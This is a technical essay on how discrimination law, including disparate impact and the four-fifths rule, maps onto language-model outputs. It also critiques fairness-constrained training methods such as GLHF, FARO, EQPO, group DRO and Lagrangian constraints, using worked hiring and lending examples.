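Most of these differences would not support a discrimination claim by themselves. Zollo and colleagues point out that the traditional statutes apply readily when a model makes an allocative decision. They argue that those laws do not apply directly to a model that only summarises, and that new rules are needed there. That seems too generous to the employer, which still has to answer for the interview rates of its whole process, summaries included. But the summary matters legally because of its effect on who gets an interview, so it would be hard to build an impact case on a colder tone that never changed a decision.

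In *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024), a disparate-treatment case, the Supreme Court held that an employee who challenges a transfer must show "some harm" to the terms or conditions of the job, but that the harm need not be significant. An extra "might" in a general-purpose chatbot's answer doesn't meet even this standard, because it doesn't affect the terms of anyone's job.

Sometimes the law protects access to information itself. In *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), a Black woman testing for discrimination alleged that a rental company told her it had no vacancies while it told a white tester that it had some. The Supreme Court held that she could sue even though she never meant to rent, because the Fair Housing Act gives people a right to truthful information about available homes. A landlord's chatbot that listed fewer vacancies for Black users would therefore likely violate the Act,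 however warm its tone. For such a chatbot, $b$ can be as simple as the share of suitable vacancies that the answer mentions. A lender could likewise check whether its chatbot tells every eligible borrower about the cheapest loan. These checks deserve priority over measures of sentiment, because a missing fact is easier to verify than a difference in tone and more likely to harm the user.

### Why reward scores cannot be compared across groups

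The reward model scores every response, but preference data do not contain the information needed to use that score as $b$.

Because the reward model learns only from differences between responses to the same prompt, adding any amount $c(x)$ to the score of every response to prompt $x$ changes nothing:

$$\sigma\big([r(x,y_1)+c(x)]-[r(x,y_2)+c(x)]\big)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big).$$

Suppose an engineer added five points to a reward model's score for every response to a woman's résumé. The model would predict the same preferences as before, but the gap between men's and women's average scores would move by five points, so a limit of half a point on that gap would be meaningless.

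The engineer can remove the arbitrary constant by measuring each response's reward relative to that of the starting model's response to the same prompt, but the scale is still a problem. A larger reward difference means that people choose the better response more often, which reflects how consistently they choose as well as how much they care. If one group's raters are more careful, their reward differences will look larger even if they gain no more. To compare gains across groups, the engineer has to assume that equally consistent choices reflect equal gains, and pairwise choices alone cannot test that assumption.

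Pooling the choices causes further trouble, because a majority can outvote a minority that cares much more. Suppose a lender's chatbot can explain an application in plain or technical language, and that for once we know how much each answer is worth to each user on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | Plain answer | Technical answer |
|---|---|---|
| Group A (20% of users) | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Group B (80% of users) | 0.7 | 0.8 |
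| Average over all users | 0.74 | 0.70 |

If everyone chooses the answer that is worth more to them, 80% will choose the technical answer and 20% the plain one. A model trained to follow the majority will therefore give the technical answer, even though the plain answer would be better on average. Distortion measures this loss. For one policy in one population, it is the welfare (average benefit) of the best fixed choice divided by the welfare that the policy delivers, here $0.74/0.70 \approx 1.06$. Researchers also use "distortion" for the worst such ratio that a training method can produce.

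Although the overall distortion is only 1.06, group A's distortion is 3, because its best answer is worth 0.9 and it receives a value of 0.3.

Noisy choices can help because they reflect how much people care. Suppose people choose the first answer with probability $\sigma(\beta(u_1-u_2))$, where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the two answers' values to them and a larger $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. With $\beta = 4$, members of group B, who hardly care, pick the technical answer only 60% of the time, while members of group A pick the plain one 92% of the time. The technical answer's overall share drops to just under half, so the plain answer, which is better overall, narrowly wins. As $\beta$ grows, mistakes become rarer and the information about how much people care disappears.

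### A guarantee for every group

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, October 2026) presents GLHF, a method that limits distortion in every group at once. The engineer names the groups beforehand, and they may overlap. GLHF keeps a separate mix of responses for each group. When a user arrives during training, it blends the mixes of all the user's groups, has the user compare two responses, and updates those groups' mixes. The finished policy can give different groups different answers.

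With enough data, each group's distortion is at most

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{e^{\beta}+1}{e^{\beta}-1}.$$

This is about 1.08 when $\beta = 1$, 2.07 when $\beta = 4$ and 5 when $\beta = 10$. Brodkey and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a lower value in the worst case, where group membership reveals nothing about preferences. The bound approaches 1 if nearly everyone in a group shares a favourite response and the limit on drift from the starting model is loose enough. In the lender's case, GLHF should learn to give group A the plain answer and group B the technical one. Average welfare would then be 0.82, higher than with any single answer.

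The statistical error for a group shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of its members in the training data. Reaching the same precision for a group that makes up 2% of users as for one that makes up half therefore takes about 25 times as many users in total.

Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on data with known benefits, 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They gave the program one simulated comparison per person and checked the result against ratings from people outside the training data. Across six overlapping groups defined by traits such as age and gender, the worst-off group's distortion averaged 1.08 with GLHF and 1.28 with the standard method, Nash learning from human feedback, which serves everyone the same mix. Serving coffees at random scored 1.12, so most of GLHF's advantage came from avoiding the standard method's harm.

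In the second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 played sixteen personas and rated six answers to a question about why the sky is blue. The worst group's distortion was 1.07 with GLHF, 1.36 with the standard method and 1.74 with a random policy. Two of the six answers were wrong, which raised the random policy's distortion. Neither test involved fine-tuning a language model or making a decision that the law regulates.

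The guarantee has a large gap as a translation of discrimination law because it compares each group only with its own best outcome, never with another group's outcome. If the best available answer is worth 0.5 to group A and 0.9 to group B, a policy that gives both groups their best has a distortion of 1 for each, but the disparity remains. The welfare bound also relies on the comparability assumption, since it requires everyone to have the same $\beta$ and the same 0-to-1 scale. GLHF needs each user's group membership in use as well as in training, and disparate-treatment law determines whether a lender may answer people differently by race. The method is of little use to the warehouse because the warehouse's preference data come from recruiters, not applicants.

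### A floor under each group's welfare

A single policy for everyone can also protect groups, if the engineer limits how badly any of them may do. In August 2026, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, showed how to maximise average welfare subject to such floors. They assume that each person's benefit is a weighted sum of fixed features of a response, such as its length or formality. They can then summarise everything a model does to people's welfare in one vector $\psi$. If $\theta_n$ is the vector of weights that person $n$ puts on the features, that person's welfare is $\theta_n^\top \psi$. The problem becomes

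$$\max_{\psi}\; \bar\theta^\top \psi \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta_n^\top \psi \ge b_n \text{ for every } n,$$

where $\bar\theta$ is the average of everyone's weights and $b_n$ is the floor for person $n$. This is a linear objective with linear limits over a convex set, which is far easier than constraining a neural network directly. To protect groups, the engineer replaces $\theta_n$ with a group's combined weights.

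They measure welfare relative to choosing between the responses at random, so a floor of zero means that nobody does worse than under a coin toss. In the lender's case, a coin toss is worth 0.6 to group A and 0.75 to group B. Always giving the plain answer has the best average, but it leaves group B at 0.7, below its floor. Group A meets its floor only if the plain answer appears at least half the time, and group B only if it appears at most half the time. Only the coin toss satisfies both floors, and it lowers average welfare from 0.74 to 0.72. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a binding floor works like extra weight on the people it protects, which here means counting each member of group B one and a half times.

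Wojtowicz and colleagues applied the method to the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared language-model responses. Under ordinary preference training, some of these people ended up worse off than under random choice. The floors prevented this but lowered average welfare, and tighter floors lowered it more. A small number of people with unusual preferences accounted for this loss. The experiment set floors for individuals, so it does not show how much protecting demographic groups would lower average welfare. The researchers warn that the guarantee is exact only if the features stay fixed and capture what people care about. Fine-tuning that changes the model's internal representation makes the guarantee approximate.

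A floor on each group's benefit guards against levelling down, but it allows any disparity as long as both groups stay above it. An engineer translating disparate-impact law would probably need to limit the gap as well.

### When the right answer differs between groups

Every measure so far that rewards identical text gives misleading results when people need different answers. For example, American guidance on quitting smoking recommends nicotine replacement and prescription drugs for most adults but not during pregnancy. A chatbot that gave everyone the same answer would give some people bad medical advice.

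*Same Question, Different Answers* (Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with questions about quitting smoking, written in the voices of twelve people of different ages, backgrounds and smoking histories. Every model mentioned prescription drugs less often to teenagers than to adults, by 32 to 67 percentage points. GPT-5.5 mentioned them in 22% of its answers to teenagers and 88% of its answers to forty-year-olds. The researchers then instructed the models to give every user a set of core facts when relevant (a "factual floor"), but let them vary their tone. This instruction narrowed the gap between teenagers and adults by 25 to 62 percentage points.

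Whether that was an improvement is debatable. The drugs lack approval for adolescents who want to quit, and Yousefi and colleagues conclude that a sound floor would have to account for age. But the official American position is that the evidence for teenagers is insufficient, not that the drugs harm them. Some of the original gap may have been appropriate caution and some of it unhelpful silence, and we cannot tell how much was which from the size of the gap.

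A better $b$ would score each answer against what that user should hear. If $K(x)$ is the list of facts that good guidance requires for the person in prompt $x$, then $b(x,y)$ is the share of $K(x)$ that the answer includes, with a deduction for anything harmful. The lists can differ between groups, but the constraint requires equal coverage of them. Somebody with medical knowledge has to write the lists, though, and a mistaken belief about a group would become part of the measure. *Large Language Models Still Exhibit Bias in Long Text* (Jeung, Jeon and colleagues, 2024) avoided this difficulty by dropping prompts that reflected real differences between groups. That was reasonable for a test of prejudice, but a deployed chatbot has to answer those questions too.

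People with the same need may not agree on what a good response should include. In interviews for *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (2026), autistic people judged advice that a model wrote with and without being told that the user was autistic. Many liked the tailored versions for being more specific. Others found them cold or stereotyped, and one said the advice read as if a non-autistic person had written it for autistic people. An average over the group would hide that disagreement, so a chatbot might do better to ask each user what they want.

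Identical treatment can also hide a disparity at the warehouse. If the model mentions every employment gap in every summary, swapping the names changes nothing, so the model would pass the counterfactual tests that Zollo and Seshadri used. But if the women who apply have more gaps, their summaries will more often discourage managers from interviewing them. To detect this, the employer has to compare interview rates for the men and women who applied, without adjusting for differences in work history.

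## Training a model under a group constraint

Once the employer has a group label for each applicant and a measure of benefit, it can write down a limit. The model then has to meet that limit while still learning to write useful summaries. Engineers developed most methods for this on ordinary classifiers and have tried only a few on language models.

### The Lagrangian method

The standard approach adds the violation to the training loss, multiplied by an adjustable number. With the four-fifths rule in its linear form, the combined loss is

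$$L(\pi,\lambda) = f(\pi) + \lambda\,(0.8\,q_A - q_B), \qquad \lambda \ge 0,$$

where $f$ is the ordinary fine-tuning loss and $\lambda$, the multiplier, works like a price on violations. The program alternates between two steps. It adjusts the model to reduce $L$ at the current price, then measures the selection rates and adjusts the price:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(0.8\,q_A - q_B)\big).$$

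The step size $\eta$ sets how fast the price reacts.

The warehouse model recommends 30% of group A and 22% of group B, a violation of 0.8 × 0.30 − 0.22 = 0.02. Suppose the multiplier starts at 0 and the step size is 10. The first update raises the multiplier to 10 × 0.02 = 0.2. The program trains the model with this multiplier for a while, then measures the rates again. If they are now 29.5% and 22.6%, the violation is 0.236 − 0.226 = 0.01, and the second update raises the multiplier to 0.3. The multiplier keeps rising, though more slowly, as long as the model breaks the limit. If more training brings the rates to 29% and 23.5%, the violation is −0.003 and the multiplier falls to 0.27.

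If training settles there, the multiplier also shows roughly how much the limit raises the ordinary loss. A value of 0.27 means loosening the limit by 0.01 would lower that loss by about 0.0027. If the model would have met the limit anyway, the multiplier falls to zero.

In reinforcement learning, where the program samples responses and scores them, the penalty for violating the constraint becomes a change in the reward. If half the training résumés come from each group and the multiplier $\lambda$ is 0.3, the program adds 0.6 to the reward of any response that recommends an applicant from group B and subtracts 0.48 from any that recommends an applicant from group A. These figures are $\lambda$ and $0.8\lambda$, each divided by the group's share of the résumés. On the reward model's scale, a gap of 0.6 between two responses means that people prefer the higher-scoring one about 65% of the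 time, so the constraint mostly changes close calls. The program can also count the yes-or-no recommendations it has sampled, so it doesn't need to replace them with probabilities.

Sampling error is a bigger practical problem. With 50 applicants from each group, the standard error of the violation is almost 0.08, four times the violation itself, so the multiplier would mostly change because of chance. Reducing the error to 0.01 takes about 3,000 applicants per group, so the program has to average over many batches before it updates the multiplier. If the step size is very large, the model can also swing from favouring one group to favouring the other before the multiplier comes down.

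### Gaps that grow without a constraint

Ordinary preference training sometimes narrows disparities by itself, as it did in OpenAI's study of users' names. It can also widen them. Guo, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits*, studied programs that see a person's details, choose one of a few actions and learn the reward for that action only. In one experiment the program guessed from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000, and earned a reward when it was right. A policy that guessed at random was right about 49.8% of one sex and 50.1% of the other. After optimization the figures were 90.2% and 73.7%, so the gap had grown from 0.003 to 0.165. (One table in the paper gives these figures for race, but two others give them for gender.)

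Starting from random guesses exaggerates the growth in the gap, because random guesses are equally accurate for every group and almost any learning will open a gap. The census program also became more accurate for both sexes. But the gap still grew, from 0.114 to 0.172, when the data came from a policy that chose one fixed answer 90% of the time. It grew in nine of the ten combinations of dataset, group and starting policy that Guo and colleagues list.

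Guo and colleagues' most realistic test used 320,120 records of messages reminding patients to collect a prescription. The program chose when to send each message. In the records, 73% of women and 69% of men responded. The researchers estimate that optimizing the timing without a constraint would raise those rates to 80% and 73%, widening the gap from four points to seven. With a constraint, the estimates are 79% and 75%. Women lose one point compared with the unconstrained policy and men gain two, but both groups respond more often than they did in the records. These are estimates from past records, not trial results, but a pharmacy would have good reason to prefer the constrained policy.

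The constrained program uses multipliers too. When one group falls behind, its rewards count for more and the other group's count for less. With a multiplier of 0.3, the weights are 1.3 and 0.7. Guo and colleagues point out that when the multiplier exceeds 1, the second weight turns negative, and training then favors worse outcomes for the group that is ahead. Capping the multiplier prevents this, but a capped multiplier may be too weak to enforce the limit.

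On the census data, a limit of 0.07 reduced the gap between the sexes from 0.165 to 0.061 and left overall accuracy at about 80%. A tighter limit of 0.05 lowered accuracy by one or two points when the data came from random guesses, and by about eight when they came from the lopsided policy. However, in 6 of the 15 settings in the main comparison, the method's average gap was above the limit.

Further training can also reverse a disparity after eliminating it. Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, asked Anthropic's models whether a law professor should admit a student to an oversubscribed class. The prompt gave the student's race, sex, grades and entrance exam score, and told the model not to base its answer on race. The researchers compared answers to prompts that differed only in the student's race. After 50 steps of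 preference training, their largest model was 15 percentage points less likely to admit a Black student than an otherwise identical white student. The difference disappeared after about 600 steps, and after 1,000 steps the model was 10 points more likely to admit the Black student.

Without the instruction to ignore race, the bias against Black students shrank with training but never disappeared. These are old models, and others may change differently during training. The experiment still illustrates why an engineer shouldn't rely on stopping training at the right moment. The training objective had no term for the gap, so nothing kept the model at equality once it got there. A pair of constraints would have counteracted a gap in either direction.

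Some employers may hope to avoid constraints by balancing the training data. Hickman, Kuruzovich and colleagues (2023), in *Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly*, tested this using data from 2,501 applicants to a service company. The company had passed Hispanic applicants at 0.62 times the rate of white applicants, and Black applicants at 0.77 times. The researchers added or removed records of successful Black and Hispanic applicants to vary these ratios in the training data from 0.6 to 1.4. They then trained 9,702 conventional models to predict the company's decisions from questionnaires, interview transcripts or both.

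Among the models that used questionnaires, raising the ratio in the data from 0.6 to 1.4 raised the ratio in the models' decisions by only 0.11 to 0.16, and accuracy tended to fall. Balancing the data changes the examples a model learns from but doesn't set a limit on its selection rates.

### The four-fifths rule inside a classifier

*Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (Khatti, Robinson and Curtis, 2025) put the four-fifths rule itself into training. It used the linear form, once in each direction, as a hard constraint on two small classifiers. One predicted income from census data, with sex as the sensitive characteristic. The other used data on law students, with race as the sensitive characteristic.

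Their first finding is that the soft probabilities that replace yes-or-no decisions can understate the disparity between groups. A common substitute passes the distance between an applicant's score and the cutoff through the sigmoid function $\sigma$. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the cutoff is 0.5, an applicant with the lowest possible score still counts as 0.38 of a selection, and one with the highest counts as only 0.62. The ratio of the two groups' softened selection rates can therefore never fall below 0.61, even if the model accepts all of one group and none of the other. In the experiments, models trained this way fell well short of the target ratio.

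The remedy is to multiply the distance by a large number first, and Khatti and colleagues used 50. In the earlier model that gave every man 0.55 and every woman 0.45, the men are now treated as 0.92 and the women as 0.08, which counts as a severe violation of the constraint. With this change, the ratio the models achieved closely matched the ratio requested. A curve this steep is nearly flat away from the cutoff, so only borderline cases give the program much information about how to adjust the model, but Khatti and colleagues did not find that this made training harder.

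The constraint reduced accuracy more when it required a larger change to the model. On the law-school data, the unconstrained model was already close to a ratio of 0.8, and accuracy stayed at about 90%. On the census data, the constraint began to affect the model at a ratio between 0.3 and 0.4, so reaching 0.8 required a much larger change. Accuracy was 81.4%, compared with 84.6% for a model under a different fairness constraint that affected it less.

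When Khatti and colleagues imposed both constraints on the census model, accuracy fell to 75.7%. They attribute the drop to meeting two standards at once, but the model may instead have learned to predict a low income for everyone. That would give an accuracy of about 76%, the share of people in the dataset who earn $50,000 or less. The separate accuracies for men (69.3%) and women (88.8%) also fit this explanation. A model that selects nobody satisfies the four-fifths constraint, because 0.8 × 0 − 0 = 0. An employer that puts the rule into training should therefore add a minimum selection rate, or the model may reject everyone.

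### Constraining the reward model

A developer who tunes a language model on preference data can apply a constraint while training the reward model, before training the policy. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this called FARO. Each preference pair also has a group label. As in ordinary training, the difference between the two responses' scores gives the probability $p$ of the choice the person made. FARO limits how much the average of $p$ may differ between groups.

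The group constraint has three versions. Demographic parity compares the groups' averages over all their examples. Equalized odds compares the averages separately for pairs that the reward model ranks correctly and pairs that it ranks wrongly, whereas the usual version sorts people by whether they are qualified. Counterfactual fairness compares groups within each level of a characteristic that may legitimately matter, such as age in a chatbot for schools. Despite its name, it does not test whether changing a person's group changes the answer.

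FARO limits the number of comparisons by anchoring them, which means comparing every group with one reference group. It also replaces the yes-or-no ranking with the probability $p$. Choi and colleagues describe the resulting soft gap as an upper bound on the true violation, but this is wrong for rankings. If $p$ is the same 0.55 for one group's pairs and 0.45 for the other's, the soft gap is 10 points, but the true gap is 100 points because the model ranks all of the first group's pairs correctly and none of the second's.

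The algorithm is a version of the Lagrangian method. In each round, the program trains the reward model with the current multipliers until the loss almost stops changing, then raises or lowers the multipliers, keeping each between 0 and a maximum $R$. After $T$ rounds, it returns the average of the parameters from all the rounds. Choi and colleagues certify that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the result exceeds the stated limits by at most the sum of three terms. The first comes from stopping each round early. The second is roughly proportional to $R/\sqrt{T}$ and shrinks with more rounds. The third is proportional to $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/n}$, where $n$ is the number of examples from the smallest group. Leaving out constants, at 95% confidence the third term is about 0.27 if the smallest group has 40 examples and 0.03 if it has 4,000.

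The proof assumes that the problem is convex, but training a neural network is not. This matters when parameters are averaged, because the published algorithm restarts the reward model from random parameters in every round. Two networks trained from different starting points can store the same skill in different places, so the average of their parameters may lack that skill. The certificate is a reasonable guide to what affects the violation, but a developer could not offer it to a regulator as a guarantee about a language model.

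### What FARO's results show

Choi and colleagues trained reward models on PRISM, whose group labels describe the raters. They tested the models on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about stereotypes. In one example, a grandfather and grandson try to book a taxi with an app, and the question is who was uncomfortable using the phone. In the ambiguous version, the right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. The bias score is 100 if every answer follows the stereotype and 0 if the answers lean neither way.

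| Model | Original bias score | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Counterfactual fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 14.73 | 6.81 | 12.96 | 10.55 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 11.91 | 9.15 | 10.86 | 9.01 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 11.44 | 9.11 | 10.87 | 8.04 |

Bias fell in every case. With demographic parity, Gemma's bias score fell by more than half, while its accuracy on the ambiguous questions barely changed, from 63.9% to 63.2%. Phi's accuracy rose by more than four points.

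However, the comparison is with the original language model, not with an unconstrained reward model trained on the same data, so some of the improvement may come from preference training in general. It is also unclear why predicting different raters' choices equally well should reduce stereotypes about the people in a question. An unconstrained reward model would have been easy to include and would have helped to clarify both points.

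FARO did have an unconstrained comparison in a smaller test, which used tabular census data about employment and no language model. The version constrained for demographic parity cut that gap from 3.7 points to 0.7, and accuracy rose slightly, from 87.7% to 88.9%. The equalized-odds gap stayed almost unchanged at about 11 points.

In the BBQ test, the program picked the answer that the reward model scored highest. In a second test, on toxic language, it picked the best of ten responses from the original language model. This reduced average toxicity by 54% to 81% with Gemma, but by less than 10% with the other two models. Choi and colleagues describe no experiment in which they tuned a policy on the fairer reward. They give formulas for adding their constraints to direct preference optimization, but no results.

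They rely instead on a theorem that a policy tuned on a FARO reward will be at least as fair as one tuned on an ordinary reward, apart from a small error. The proof starts from the correct observation that, for a given prompt, a larger difference in reward produces a larger difference in the probabilities of the responses. The proof then concludes that a smaller violation in the reward model must produce a smaller disparity in the policy, which doesn't follow.

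The warehouse provides a counterexample. Suppose the recruiters preferred responses that recommended men and responses that rejected women. An ordinary reward model assigns the recruiters' choices a probability of 90% on men's résumés but only 60% on women's, perhaps because it was trained on fewer women's résumés. By FARO's standard this is a 30-point violation, and the constraint might bring both figures to 85%. Suppose we then tune a policy on each reward model, with $\beta = 1$ and a starting model that recommends half of each group. The policy tuned on the ordinary reward recommends 90% of the men and 40% of the women, while the one tuned on the FARO reward recommends 85% and 15%. The gap grows from 50 points to 70 because the constrained reward model better predicts the recruiters' preference for rejecting women.

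Choi and colleagues also give a bound on how much fine-tuning can increase a disparity $\Delta$:

$$\Delta(\pi_\beta) \le \Delta(\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\beta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}.$$

No disparity can exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative once the KL divergence reaches 0.5. That is a small drift for a whole summary, since the divergence adds up over all its words. Guaranteeing that the gap grows by at most three points would require a divergence below 0.00045. The bound can also fail for small groups because it uses the average drift over all prompts. Suppose group B makes up 2% of applicants, and fine-tuning raises its selection rate from 50% to 90% and changes nothing else. The overall divergence is about 0.007, so the bound puts the maximum change at 12 points, but the actual change is 40.

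A developer could correct FARO by making it compare how strongly the reward model favours recommending over rejecting in each group. Even then, fine-tuning can magnify any remaining gap. If the reward model favours recommending with a probability of 55% for group A and 45% for group B, and $\beta$ is 0.1, a policy that started by recommending 50% of each group ends up recommending about 88% of group A and 12% of group B. Choi and colleagues used values of $\beta$ in this range. Measuring and constraining the policy's own decisions is safer.

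### Protecting the worst-off group

In *Attribute Controlled Fine-tuning for Large Language Models*, Meng, Mehrabi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned language models under a constraint on the models' output to reduce toxicity. A program can judge whether a single response is toxic, but it has to compare multiple responses to find a gap between groups.

The best-known way to bring groups into the tuning of a policy is to minimise the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

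$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{g}\ \ell_g(\pi),$$

where $\ell_g$ is the average training loss on group $g$'s examples. This is group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO. Worst-group preference optimization applies it to preference data. In practice the program gives each group a weight, multiplies the weight by $e^{\eta \ell_g}$ after each round, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. If two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.4 and 0.7, a step size of 1 changes the weights to about 43% and 57%. The program then concentrates on the second group until the first becomes the worse-off one.

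Minimising the worst-off group's loss protects against levelling down, because making one group worse off never lowers another group's loss. But it does not limit the gap between groups. Suppose the program maximises the lowest selection rate, and it can recommend either 30% of group A and 22% of group B, or 40% and 24%. It will choose the second option because group B does better, although the adverse-impact ratio falls from 0.73 to 0.60. With a limit on the gap, it might instead recommend 22% of both groups, which helps nobody. If the number of interviews is fixed, the two aims largely coincide, since an extra place for group B has to come from group A. In preference tuning, though, the loss usually measures how well the model fits people's choices, so the worst-off group may be a group of raters rather than applicants.

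Dai, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *EQPO*, took a related approach with models that diagnose illness from medical images. They started from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the "group" is a set of answers to the same question and has nothing to do with demographics. GRPO scores each answer against the average of its set. EQPO then divides that score by

$$T = \sqrt{N}\,\bar r,$$

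where $N$ is the number of examples from the patient's demographic group and $\bar r$ is the group's average reward. It divides by a second factor of the same kind for the medical domain, then rescales the whole batch.

Suppose a batch has 900 patients from one group, whom the model diagnoses correctly 80% of the time, and 100 from another, whom it diagnoses correctly 50% of the time. Then $T$ is 24 for the first group and 5 for the second, so each patient in the smaller group counts almost five times as much. The smaller group's share of the training signal rises from 10% to about 35%. When patients' demographics are missing, EQPO clusters cases by the pattern of rewards the model's answers received and treats each cluster as a group. These clusters are levels of difficulty, which may not match a protected group.

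Dai and colleagues tested EQPO on seven datasets covering five kinds of imaging. They measured performance with F1, which combines the share of cases a model catches with the share of its positive diagnoses that are correct. With QoQ-Med3-8B, EQPO reduced the largest F1 gap between groups by 42.7% compared with GRPO, from about 0.09 to 0.05. With MedGemma-4B, it narrowed the gap between groups in how reliable diagnoses were by 27.2% compared with other bias-reducing methods, and raised F1 by 12.5%. Fairness and accuracy can plausibly improve together when a model has been performing poorly on some groups of patients.

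Adding group DRO to GRPO when training QoQ-Med3-8B reduced one measure of unequal error rates from 10.4 to 7.0 but widened the gap in the reliability of diagnoses from 16.6 to 25.2. A developer therefore has to decide which disparity matters before choosing a method.

EQPO has no stated limit, so nobody can check whether a model complies. Its weights also depend on group size even after a gap has closed. If the model is right about 40% of the 900 patients in the large group and 80% of the 100 in the small group, each patient in the small group still counts one and a half times as much as one in the large group. A Lagrangian multiplier would instead give more weight to the large group, because it is behind. EQPO also needs correct diagnoses to train on, and the warehouse has only its recruiters' opinions of who would make a good supervisor.

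### Training on what happens downstream

*Foundation Models at Work* (Korkmaz, Nair and colleagues, 2025) addresses a problem closer to the warehouse's. Its system, AutoRefine, rewrites job advertisements so that a matching engine suggests a more varied set of candidates. The engine, built to imitate a real hiring platform, picks the candidates whose profiles are most similar to the advertisement. The reward rises as the mix of sexes and locations among those candidates gets closer to a target mix. A second model learns to predict this reward and adjusts the word probabilities of a tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The edits can be minor, such as changing "maniacally focused on" to "dedicated to".

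Korkmaz and colleagues measured the impact ratio from New York City's audit rules only afterwards. For each advertisement, they took the 50 most relevant candidates of each sex and compared the shares that reached the top ten. They then averaged the ratios across advertisements separately for each sex, so both averages can be below 1. In the table, a target score closer to zero is better.

| Candidates | Target score | Women's impact ratio | Men's impact ratio |
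|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News posts | −23.48 → −20.17 | 0.84 → 0.84 | 0.76 → 0.78 |
| Online biographies | −6.14 → −5.93 | 0.70 → 0.55 | 0.89 → 0.97 |
| Hiring platform | −20.96 → −22.67 | 0.62 → 0.67 | 0.63 → 0.59 |

The score that AutoRefine trained on was a poor guide to the ratio. The score improved on the biographies while the women's ratio fell sharply, and it got worse on the real platform's data while the women's ratio rose, though that rise was not significant at the 5% level. The ratios are noisy because each advertisement has only ten places, and averaging them adds the same distortion as averaging ratios across training batches. Even so, a developer who wants a particular ratio would do better to train directly on the selection rates.

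FARO, EQPO and AutoRefine all leave the adverse-impact ratio out of training, and Khatti and colleagues used it only on small classifiers. There is no obvious technical obstacle to using it on a language model. The warehouse screener already produces recommendations, and the Lagrangian method turns their selection rates into the small bonuses and deductions described above. A convincing experiment would tune two copies of the same model on the same résumés, one with the constraint and one without. It would then run both copies on several thousand new applicants, the way the employer would, and count the recommendations each made. It would also report how many people from each group the constrained model recommended, to show whether it met the limit by recommending fewer people from every group.

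## Business necessity and the search for a less discriminatory model

Under a group constraint, an employer sets the largest gap between groups it will accept, and the model is trained to be as useful as possible within that limit. The later steps of a disparate impact case, business necessity and the less discriminatory alternative, suggest instead setting how useful the model must be and then making the gap as small as possible.

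### A limit on the gap or a floor under usefulness

Let $U(\pi)$ be the model's usefulness to the employer and $g(\pi)$ the gap between groups. The two problems are

$$\max_{\pi}\, U(\pi)\ \text{ subject to }\ g(\pi)\le\epsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_{\pi}\, g(\pi)\ \text{ subject to }\ U(\pi)\ge u.$$

Suppose the warehouse employer has tuned four versions of its screener:

| Model | Accuracy | Gap |
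|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 9 points |
| 2 | 81.5% | 5 points |
| 3 | 81% | 3 points |
| 4 | 78% | 1 point |

A limit of 3 points and a floor of 81% both select model 3. In general, if the floor is set to the usefulness of the most useful model within the limit, both problems give the same model, provided there are no ties. Any other model that meets the floor with no larger a gap is also within the limit, so it can only be tied with the first model in usefulness. This holds even if the problem is not convex.

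The problems give different answers when the employer sets its numbers before finding better models. Suppose a fifth version has an accuracy of 80.9% and a gap of 1 point. An employer with a 3-point limit on the gap would keep model 3, because it is slightly more accurate. An employer with an accuracy floor of 80.5% would switch, because it chooses the smallest gap among the models that meet the floor. The limit gives an employer no reason to reduce the gap further once its model meets it.

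But a floor of 82% would leave only model 1, and the employer could then call that model's nine-point gap necessary. The outcome therefore depends on where the floor is set and what $U$ measures. The average reward score is a poor choice of $U$ for written summaries because its scale is arbitrary. The employer could instead require that managers, in blind comparisons, prefer the new model's summaries to the old one's at least 48% of the time.

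### Which disparities the job explains

Yu and colleagues built PopResume's artificial résumés to study both the size of a gap and how it arises. They divide the effect of sex or race on a model's score into a part that runs through job-relevant qualifications (education and years of experience), a part that runs through proxies (name and home state), and a remainder they call the direct effect.

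Suppose being male rather than female raises the average score from 66 to 72. The auditor estimates what men would score with the qualifications, names and addresses they would have had as women. If that score is 67, the direct effect is one point, and the other five come from differences in the résumé. Restoring the men's own qualifications raises the score to 71, and then restoring their names and addresses raises it to 72. If names and addresses are restored first, the score might rise to 69, and then to 72 with qualifications. The method averages the two orders, so it attributes 3.5 points to qualifications and 1.5 to names and addresses, which act as proxies for sex.

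Yu and colleagues applied this to 120 combinations of model, job, résumé format and characteristic. In 53 of them, qualifications and proxies both had significant effects. The disparity ran only through qualifications in six and only through proxies in another six. In six more, the direct and indirect effects roughly cancelled, so an auditor who compared average scores would have found no disparity.

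The direct effect was also significant in 49 of the 80 combinations where the résumé did not state the applicant's sex or race or include a photo. Yu and colleagues conclude that models infer these characteristics and use them directly. However, a model can infer an applicant's sex only from something in the résumé, and an effect that runs through the name should count as a proxy effect. The direct effect may come from the estimation method, which has to estimate how men with women's names would score from data that include hardly any such men. The researchers also merge the values of variables that have very many, and the effect of any detail lost this way can end up in the direct effect. An auditor would do better to add the direct and proxy effects and treat the total as the part of the disparity that qualifications do not explain.

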